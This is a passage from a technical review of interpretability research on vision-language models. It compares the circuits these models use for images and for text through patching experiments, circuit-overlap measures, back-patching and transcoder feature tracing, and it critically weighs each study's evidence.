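Luger and colleagues studied these three heads on text, so the results don't show how common the problem is when a VLM processes images. But most VLM backbones were trained on text before they received any images, and their heads probably had functions then that they may still perform. A head that retrieves the banana's colour from image tokens may also retrieve a colour from a written description. Nikankin and colleagues found that image and text versions of a task use largely separate circuits, which suggests that many heads don't work this way but doesn't rule out that a particular head does. Running the model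 on ordinary text and varied images would show what else activates a supposed grounding head. If the head retrieved "blue" equally well from a sentence, removing it would still impair grounding, but the name "grounding head" would be too narrow.

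## How do circuits for images compare with circuits for text?

A VLM can learn that a banana is blue from a photograph or from a sentence. If it names the colour with the same heads and MLPs in both cases, much of what researchers know about text circuits should also apply to images. Researchers understand text circuits better because they have studied them for longer and text makes the experiments easier.

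### Two text circuits from 2022

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 small performs the two-names task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They worked backwards from the output with path patching and found three main steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and record that this name is a repeat.
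2. At the last position, other heads pick up this record and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Those later heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

The whole circuit has 26 heads and uses 1.1% of the possible combinations of head and position. Since the circuit depends on detecting the repeated name, adding a sentence that repeats "Mary" should cause more errors, and it did. The model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%.

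Even this circuit is incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and the largest gap they found was 87% of the model's original logit difference.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used causal tracing to study 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. The researchers added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one internal state at a time. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject as the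 model processes the end of the name, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the prompt.

In both studies, the prompts were short and the researchers knew which tokens held the important information. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates and one-token names, so they could replace the names with random ones without changing any other word. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose the two-names task for similar reasons.

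*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that, on the two-names task, circuits at 5% of full size had a faithfulness of 0.94 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1.06 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Most of the VLMs that researchers have patched are about as large, so model size no longer explains why text is easier.

### What changes with an image

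The name "Mary" is one token, but pictures in a sample from *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) average 209 tokens in Qwen3-VL and 270 in Qwen2.5-VL. Many image tokens carry little information. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) classifies about 40% of them as "sink" or "dead" tokens, and the vectors of sink tokens hardly change between pictures.

Images also have no exact equivalent of a word swap, even with semantic image pairs or recoloured objects. Token positions don't line up between images and text either, because no single image token corresponds to the last token of "Space Needle".

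The image encoder adds a stage of computation that text doesn't need. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) points out that methods for finding circuits of connected parts were developed and tested only on language models, and that adapting them to vision transformers takes work.

The comparison also depends on how a model combines images and text. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) lists several designs besides the usual encoder joined to a language model. In Chameleon, images and words share one vocabulary, while BAGEL and Janus-Pro are trained to generate images as well as interpret them. In the study, removing a direction that separates vision from language in the models' hidden states impaired performance on navigation problems stated entirely in text, but not on logic problems. Training on images can therefore change how a model handles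 text, so a text circuit in a VLM may differ from the one in its original language model.

Most methods carry over to images with some changes:

| Method | What carries over | What needs adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | replacing activations and scoring the effect | the paired inputs, and the choice of positions |
| Path patching | testing whether one head feeds another | the start of the path, which may be spread over many image tokens |
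| Attribution patching | estimating the effect of every part at once | the blended inputs, which don't resemble real photographs |
| Logit lens | reading the last position | reading image tokens, whose vectors may not resemble words |
| Search for retrieval heads | looking for heads that find evidence | the test for copying words |

Retrieval heads are attention heads that find a relevant passage in a long text. Researchers had identified them in language models by checking whether a head copies the passage word by word, but a photograph has no words to copy. Li and colleagues instead measured each head's attention from the question to the evidence, then subtracted its attention to the evidence when "N/A" replaced the question.

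One study of six VLMs compared the top 5% of attention heads for finding a sentence with the top 5% for finding a picture. On average, the two sets shared 51% of their heads, compared with 5% expected by chance. When the same sentence was shown as an image, the heads for finding it had a 79% overlap with those for ordinary text. This second comparison is fairer because only the format changes. In the picture task, the model has to match an image to one of several options, and this difference in task probably explains some of the lower overlap.

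Many of these heads come from the language backbone. Of the 58 text-retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, 46 were also among the top heads in the text-only Qwen3-8B. Masking 58 retrieval heads severely disrupted the search for both sentences and pictures, while masking random heads in the same layers disrupted it less. Images and text seem to share many components, at least for finding evidence.

### One task in two formats

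The most detailed comparison of full circuits is still the one that Nikankin and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025. They wrote text and image versions of five tasks and tested three models. The last three columns give each model's accuracy on text, then on images:

| Task | Text version | Image version | Qwen2-VL 7B | Pixtral 12B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | a list of objects | a picture of objects | 79.3%, 70.9% | 49.3%, 66.1% | 89.3%, 73.4% |
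| Arithmetic | a typed sum or product | the same in a picture | 99.2%, 67.6% | 25.7%, 22.7% | 99.0%, 87.5% |
| Colour by position | a description of four objects | a picture of four objects | 86.8%, 74.2% | 77.4%, 80.6% | 76.1%, 46.0% |
| Factual recall | a person's or landmark's name | a photograph | 73.5%, 68.1% | 83.4%, 45.0% | 80.7%, 66.5% |
| Sentiment | a description of a scene | a picture of the scene | 97.4%, 92.6% | 98.3%, 69.7% | 98.7%, 92.6% |

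The models did better on text in 13 of the 15 comparisons. Nikankin and colleagues kept positions aligned within each task by using only names that filled a fixed number of tokens and cutting scene descriptions to 20 tokens. They also removed photographs that revealed the answer, such as a basketball player holding a ball.

The text circuits that passed the 80% faithfulness test contained 7% of the parts on average, about half the share in the image circuits. The researchers then split each circuit into three groups of positions: the data (the image or its text equivalent), the query (the question) and the last position, where the model produces its answer.

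To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared parts by the number of parts in either circuit. This ratio is called intersection over union (IoU). They corrected it for the overlap between random circuits of the same sizes:

$$\mathrm{NIoU} = \frac{\mathrm{IoU} - \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{random}}}{1 - \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{random}}}$$

The overlap between image and text circuits was close to zero at the data positions, 12% at the query and 38% at the last position. It averaged 18% across whole circuits. The low overlap at the query is surprising because both versions of the task use almost the same question.

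These percentages make the circuits look more separate than they are. If two circuits have 100 parts each and share 30 of them, their IoU before the correction for chance is 30/170, or 0.18. The 51% of retrieval heads that Li and colleagues found in both sets would be an IoU of 0.34.

A difference in circuit size also limits the IoU. In Qwen2-VL, the text circuit for naming a colour by position contains 2% of the model's parts, and the image circuit contains 8%. Even if the image circuit included the whole text circuit, the IoU would be only 0.25, but the correction still treats 1 as the maximum. This limit could matter less at the query and the last position if most of the image circuit's extra parts are at the image tokens.

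### Can one circuit use the other's parts?

Two sets of parts can do the same job even if they share none. Nikankin and colleagues tested whether this is true of the text and image circuits by swapping one group of parts at a time between them. For example, they replaced the parts that the text circuit uses at the question's tokens with those that the image circuit uses there, then measured faithfulness again. They did the same in the other direction and compared the results with swaps for random parts.

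Swapping the query parts or the last-position parts between the image and text circuits had little effect. Swapping the data parts lowered faithfulness to the level of random parts. So the model processes image and text data differently, but it processes the question and produces the answer in similar ways, even though it uses largely different parts for each modality.

Redundancy could explain the low overlap even if the model has no separate circuits specialised for images and text. If many sets of heads can process "What colour is it?", small differences in the scores may determine which set is included in each circuit. Comparing two text circuits found from different halves of the text prompts would show how much of the low overlap is due to format.

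The result at the data positions is harder to explain this way, because the swapped parts failed to perform the task. Image and text processing seem to differ mainly in how the model prepares the evidence, before it uses that evidence to answer.

### Moving late image vectors to earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues next compared the vectors at the image tokens with those for the equivalent text. The two became more similar in later layers, but by then much of the image information had already moved to other tokens. Salazar and colleagues found something similar on tasks where visual information passes through the question's tokens. Once the information had moved there in the middle layers, patching the image tokens no longer affected the answer, so any later improvement in the image tokens would come too late to change it.

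Back-patching gives the model access to the later vectors sooner:

1. Run the model on the image and save the vectors at all image tokens in a late layer.
2. Run it again on the same image and overwrite the image tokens in an earlier layer with the saved vectors.
3. Let the rest of the network continue as usual.

The question's tokens can then attend to a more text-like version of the image. The method needs no training and no second image. It raised accuracy on the image tasks by 4.6 points on average, which Nikankin and colleagues calculate closes 32% of the accuracy gap between images and text. It also raised accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 points on 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs.

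The improvement was uneven. Pixtral gained 17.8 points on sentiment, about a quarter of the total gain across all 15 combinations of model and task. Gemma 3 gained only 1.5 points on colour by position, where it was 30 points worse on images than on text. The best layers to copy between also varied widely. Copying from around layer 11 to around layer 7 worked best for arithmetic in Qwen2-VL, while copying from around layer 36 to around layer 5 worked best for counting in Gemma 3.

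Nikankin and colleagues chose the best layers for each task from hundreds of combinations, which may have inflated the gains. Choosing the layers on one set of images and measuring accuracy on another would remove this bias.

Back-patching sends the image through some layers twice, so the improvement could have come simply from extra computation. To test this, the researchers also back-patched the text prompts, and the gains were smaller than with images in about 79% of cases. But accuracy on the text prompts often had little room to improve. Qwen2-VL already got 99.2% of the text arithmetic right, so back-patching could have added at most 0.8 points. A control on text questions as difficult as the image questions would be more convincing.

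Back-patching is good evidence that some image information becomes useful too late. But about two-thirds of the gap remained even when patching used the best layers, so the result doesn't show that timing explains all of it.

### Recognising a landmark too late

Timing may matter most when the model must identify something before recalling a fact about it. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) asked 14 VLMs factual questions about pictures, such as who invented the object shown. They kept only pictures whose subject the VLM could name, then compared its answer with the one that it or its language backbone gave to a text-only version of the question that named the subject.

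Eleven models did worse with images. Some of the differences were only 2 or 3 points on 1,000 questions and could be noise, but the LLaVA models lost 11 to 18 points. The table covers the five models whose internal mechanisms Venhoff and colleagues studied. The last two columns give accuracy when the models reasoned in writing before answering:

| Model | Text | Image | Text, with reasoning | Image, with reasoning |
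|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| LLaVA-MORE 8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |

Attribution patching showed that the text models used early layers at the subject's name and later layers at the last position, much as Meng and colleagues had found. With images, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 also used both sites, but the LLaVA models used only the later one. Probes at the question's tokens could identify the subject from the earliest layers in Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, but only from the middle-to-late layers in LLaVA. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that LLaVA recognises the subject after the early MLPs that would normally recall facts about it.

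The text-only model read the subject's name, and its early MLP outputs were then copied into the LLaVA models. This recovered 35% of the answers that the text-only model got right and the LLaVA models got wrong. Inserting the same outputs at a random position recovered 16%, and back-patching recovered 13%.

The experiment shows that inserting vectors from the text model's early MLPs can correct LLaVA's answer. It is weaker evidence that LLaVA fails because it lacks this information, since the inserted vectors may already contain the fact. The comparison with random positions also favours the main method, because that method uses the text model's answer to choose where to insert the vectors.

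Venhoff and colleagues ran back-patching differently from Nikankin and colleagues, so their result is not clearly a failure to replicate. They used one fixed range of layers per model, and in LLaVA-1.5-13B they copied into layers 13 to 23, which may be after the early MLPs they wanted to reach. Nikankin and colleagues had also found little benefit for factual recall, with gains of 0.3 to 2.4 points.

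The two studies' results also differ for Gemma 3 12B. It did equally well with text and images in Venhoff and colleagues' test, but 14 points worse with images in the other study. Venhoff and colleagues discarded pictures that the model couldn't identify, so the model's failure to recognize some pictures probably explains much of the gap.

### Do early layers favour text?

*Process then Retrieve* proposes a reason for the delay. At the input to PaliGemma's backbone, an image vector's nearest neighbours are patches showing related things, while a word vector's are mostly spelling variants. The encoder has already extracted meaning from the image, but the backbone still has to compute what the words mean in context. On this account, the early layers mainly process text, and the model retrieves visual information later.

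The account agrees with *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, which found that image vectors enter the backbone more similar to its middle-layer vectors than to its early-layer ones. It would also help explain Venhoff and colleagues' results, because MLPs that learned to recognise a landmark's name from early word vectors might not recognise the landmark from image vectors that look so different.

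The patching evidence in *Process then Retrieve* is less convincing. *Process then Retrieve* copied activations from layers 2 to 4 into layers 15 to 17 of PaliGemma 3B, which has 18 layers. Copying the image tokens barely changed the output, while copying the text tokens changed it drastically. It concludes that image vectors need little further processing in the backbone. But if information from the image has already moved into later tokens by layer 15, replacing the image tokens there can't have much effect. The text tokens include the last position, so replacing them overwrites the vector from which the model produces its answer.

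The image vectors also change more than their similarity between neighbouring layers suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.91, the value reported for one pair of late layers, means a turn of about 24 degrees. Four such turns in the same direction would make a vector roughly perpendicular to its original direction. Late image vectors could therefore differ enough from early ones to be more useful, as back-patching suggests.

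The attention measurements have a similar problem because they are averages per token. In PaliGemma 3B, an average text token received about 0.005 of the last position's attention, and an average image token received less than 0.001 in most layers. But a picture has 1,024 image tokens, so an average of 0.0005 would add up to about half of all attention. In Qwen2-VL 2B, attention from text tokens was even higher per image token (0.0032) than per text token (0.0012).

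In another test, the researchers replaced eight image vectors with the vectors of similar caption words. Attention to those positions rose, and they infer that the model attends more to tokens that still need processing. The model could also be responding to anything that looks like a word. Inserting unrelated words would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Tracing features instead of heads

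Another approach breaks each MLP's computation into smaller parts called features, which ideally stand for recognisable concepts such as "Mars" or "the digit 3". A transcoder is a separate network that learns to imitate an MLP using only a few active features at a time:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

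Here $x$ is the MLP's input and $z$ lists how active each feature is. Researchers can then estimate how much one feature contributes to a later one and draw the strongest contributions as a graph.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, from February 2026, traced circuits in Gemma 3 4B. The researchers gave the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet", then suppressed its visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth. Later features and the model's output changed to match Earth. Features that combined visual and semantic information appeared only from about layer 20 of 34. When the picture showed "1 + 2", features for a visual "3" became active in intermediate layers, which suggests that the model did some of the arithmetic visually.

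Tracing circuits for images is harder than tracing circuits for text because an image token has no readable label. The researchers examined pictures that activated each feature and grouped similar features by hand. Many visual features were near-duplicates. Analysing the roughly 1,000 features in one graph took 20 GPU hours. The researchers judged the interventions by inspecting the outputs, so there is no faithfulness score to compare with those for text circuits.

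In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (May 2026), Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues trained new transcoders with 40,960 features per layer for the same model. They used the features to rank image patches by their contribution to a word in a caption, then removed the top-ranked patches. In their examples, this lowered the word's probability more than removing the patches chosen with a sparse autoencoder did.

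As a control, the paper paired questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" with unrelated photographs. Removing the top-ranked patches had almost no effect, which the paper presents as evidence that the method is specific to visual grounding. However, no patch matters for that question, so removing any ten should have almost no effect, even if a poor method had chosen them. The graphs are better evidence because they showed few connections between the image and the answer.

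Damianos and colleagues also tried to detect hallucinations from the shape of the graphs. They used 100 answers that GPT-5 had labelled as hallucinated and 50 that it had labelled as correct. A classifier based on five graph properties, such as how far apart the connected tokens were, reached an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.55 for random guesses. The signal is weak, and some of it may reflect differences in the length or wording of the answers.

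Transcoders don't explain why attention heads attend where they do, which is an important part of grounding. The method in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* holds attention patterns fixed while it calculates contributions between features, so it can show that visual information reached "blue" through certain MLP features, but not why a head attended to the banana. Patching the heads that set those attention patterns, as Gandikota and colleagues did with their binding and gaze heads, could supply that explanation.

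It may also be possible to interpret MLPs without training transcoders. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers had underestimated how understandable individual neurons are. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in the text-only model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% have one main job and only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

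Neither Cammarata's language-model audit nor the essay's work on image-recognition networks tests visual grounding in a VLM. The circuits that Nikankin and colleagues found already include individual MLP neurons, so those circuits would be a good place to start. Researchers could check whether a neuron that responds to the word "blue" also responds to an image of a blue banana, and whether silencing it changes the model's answer in both cases.
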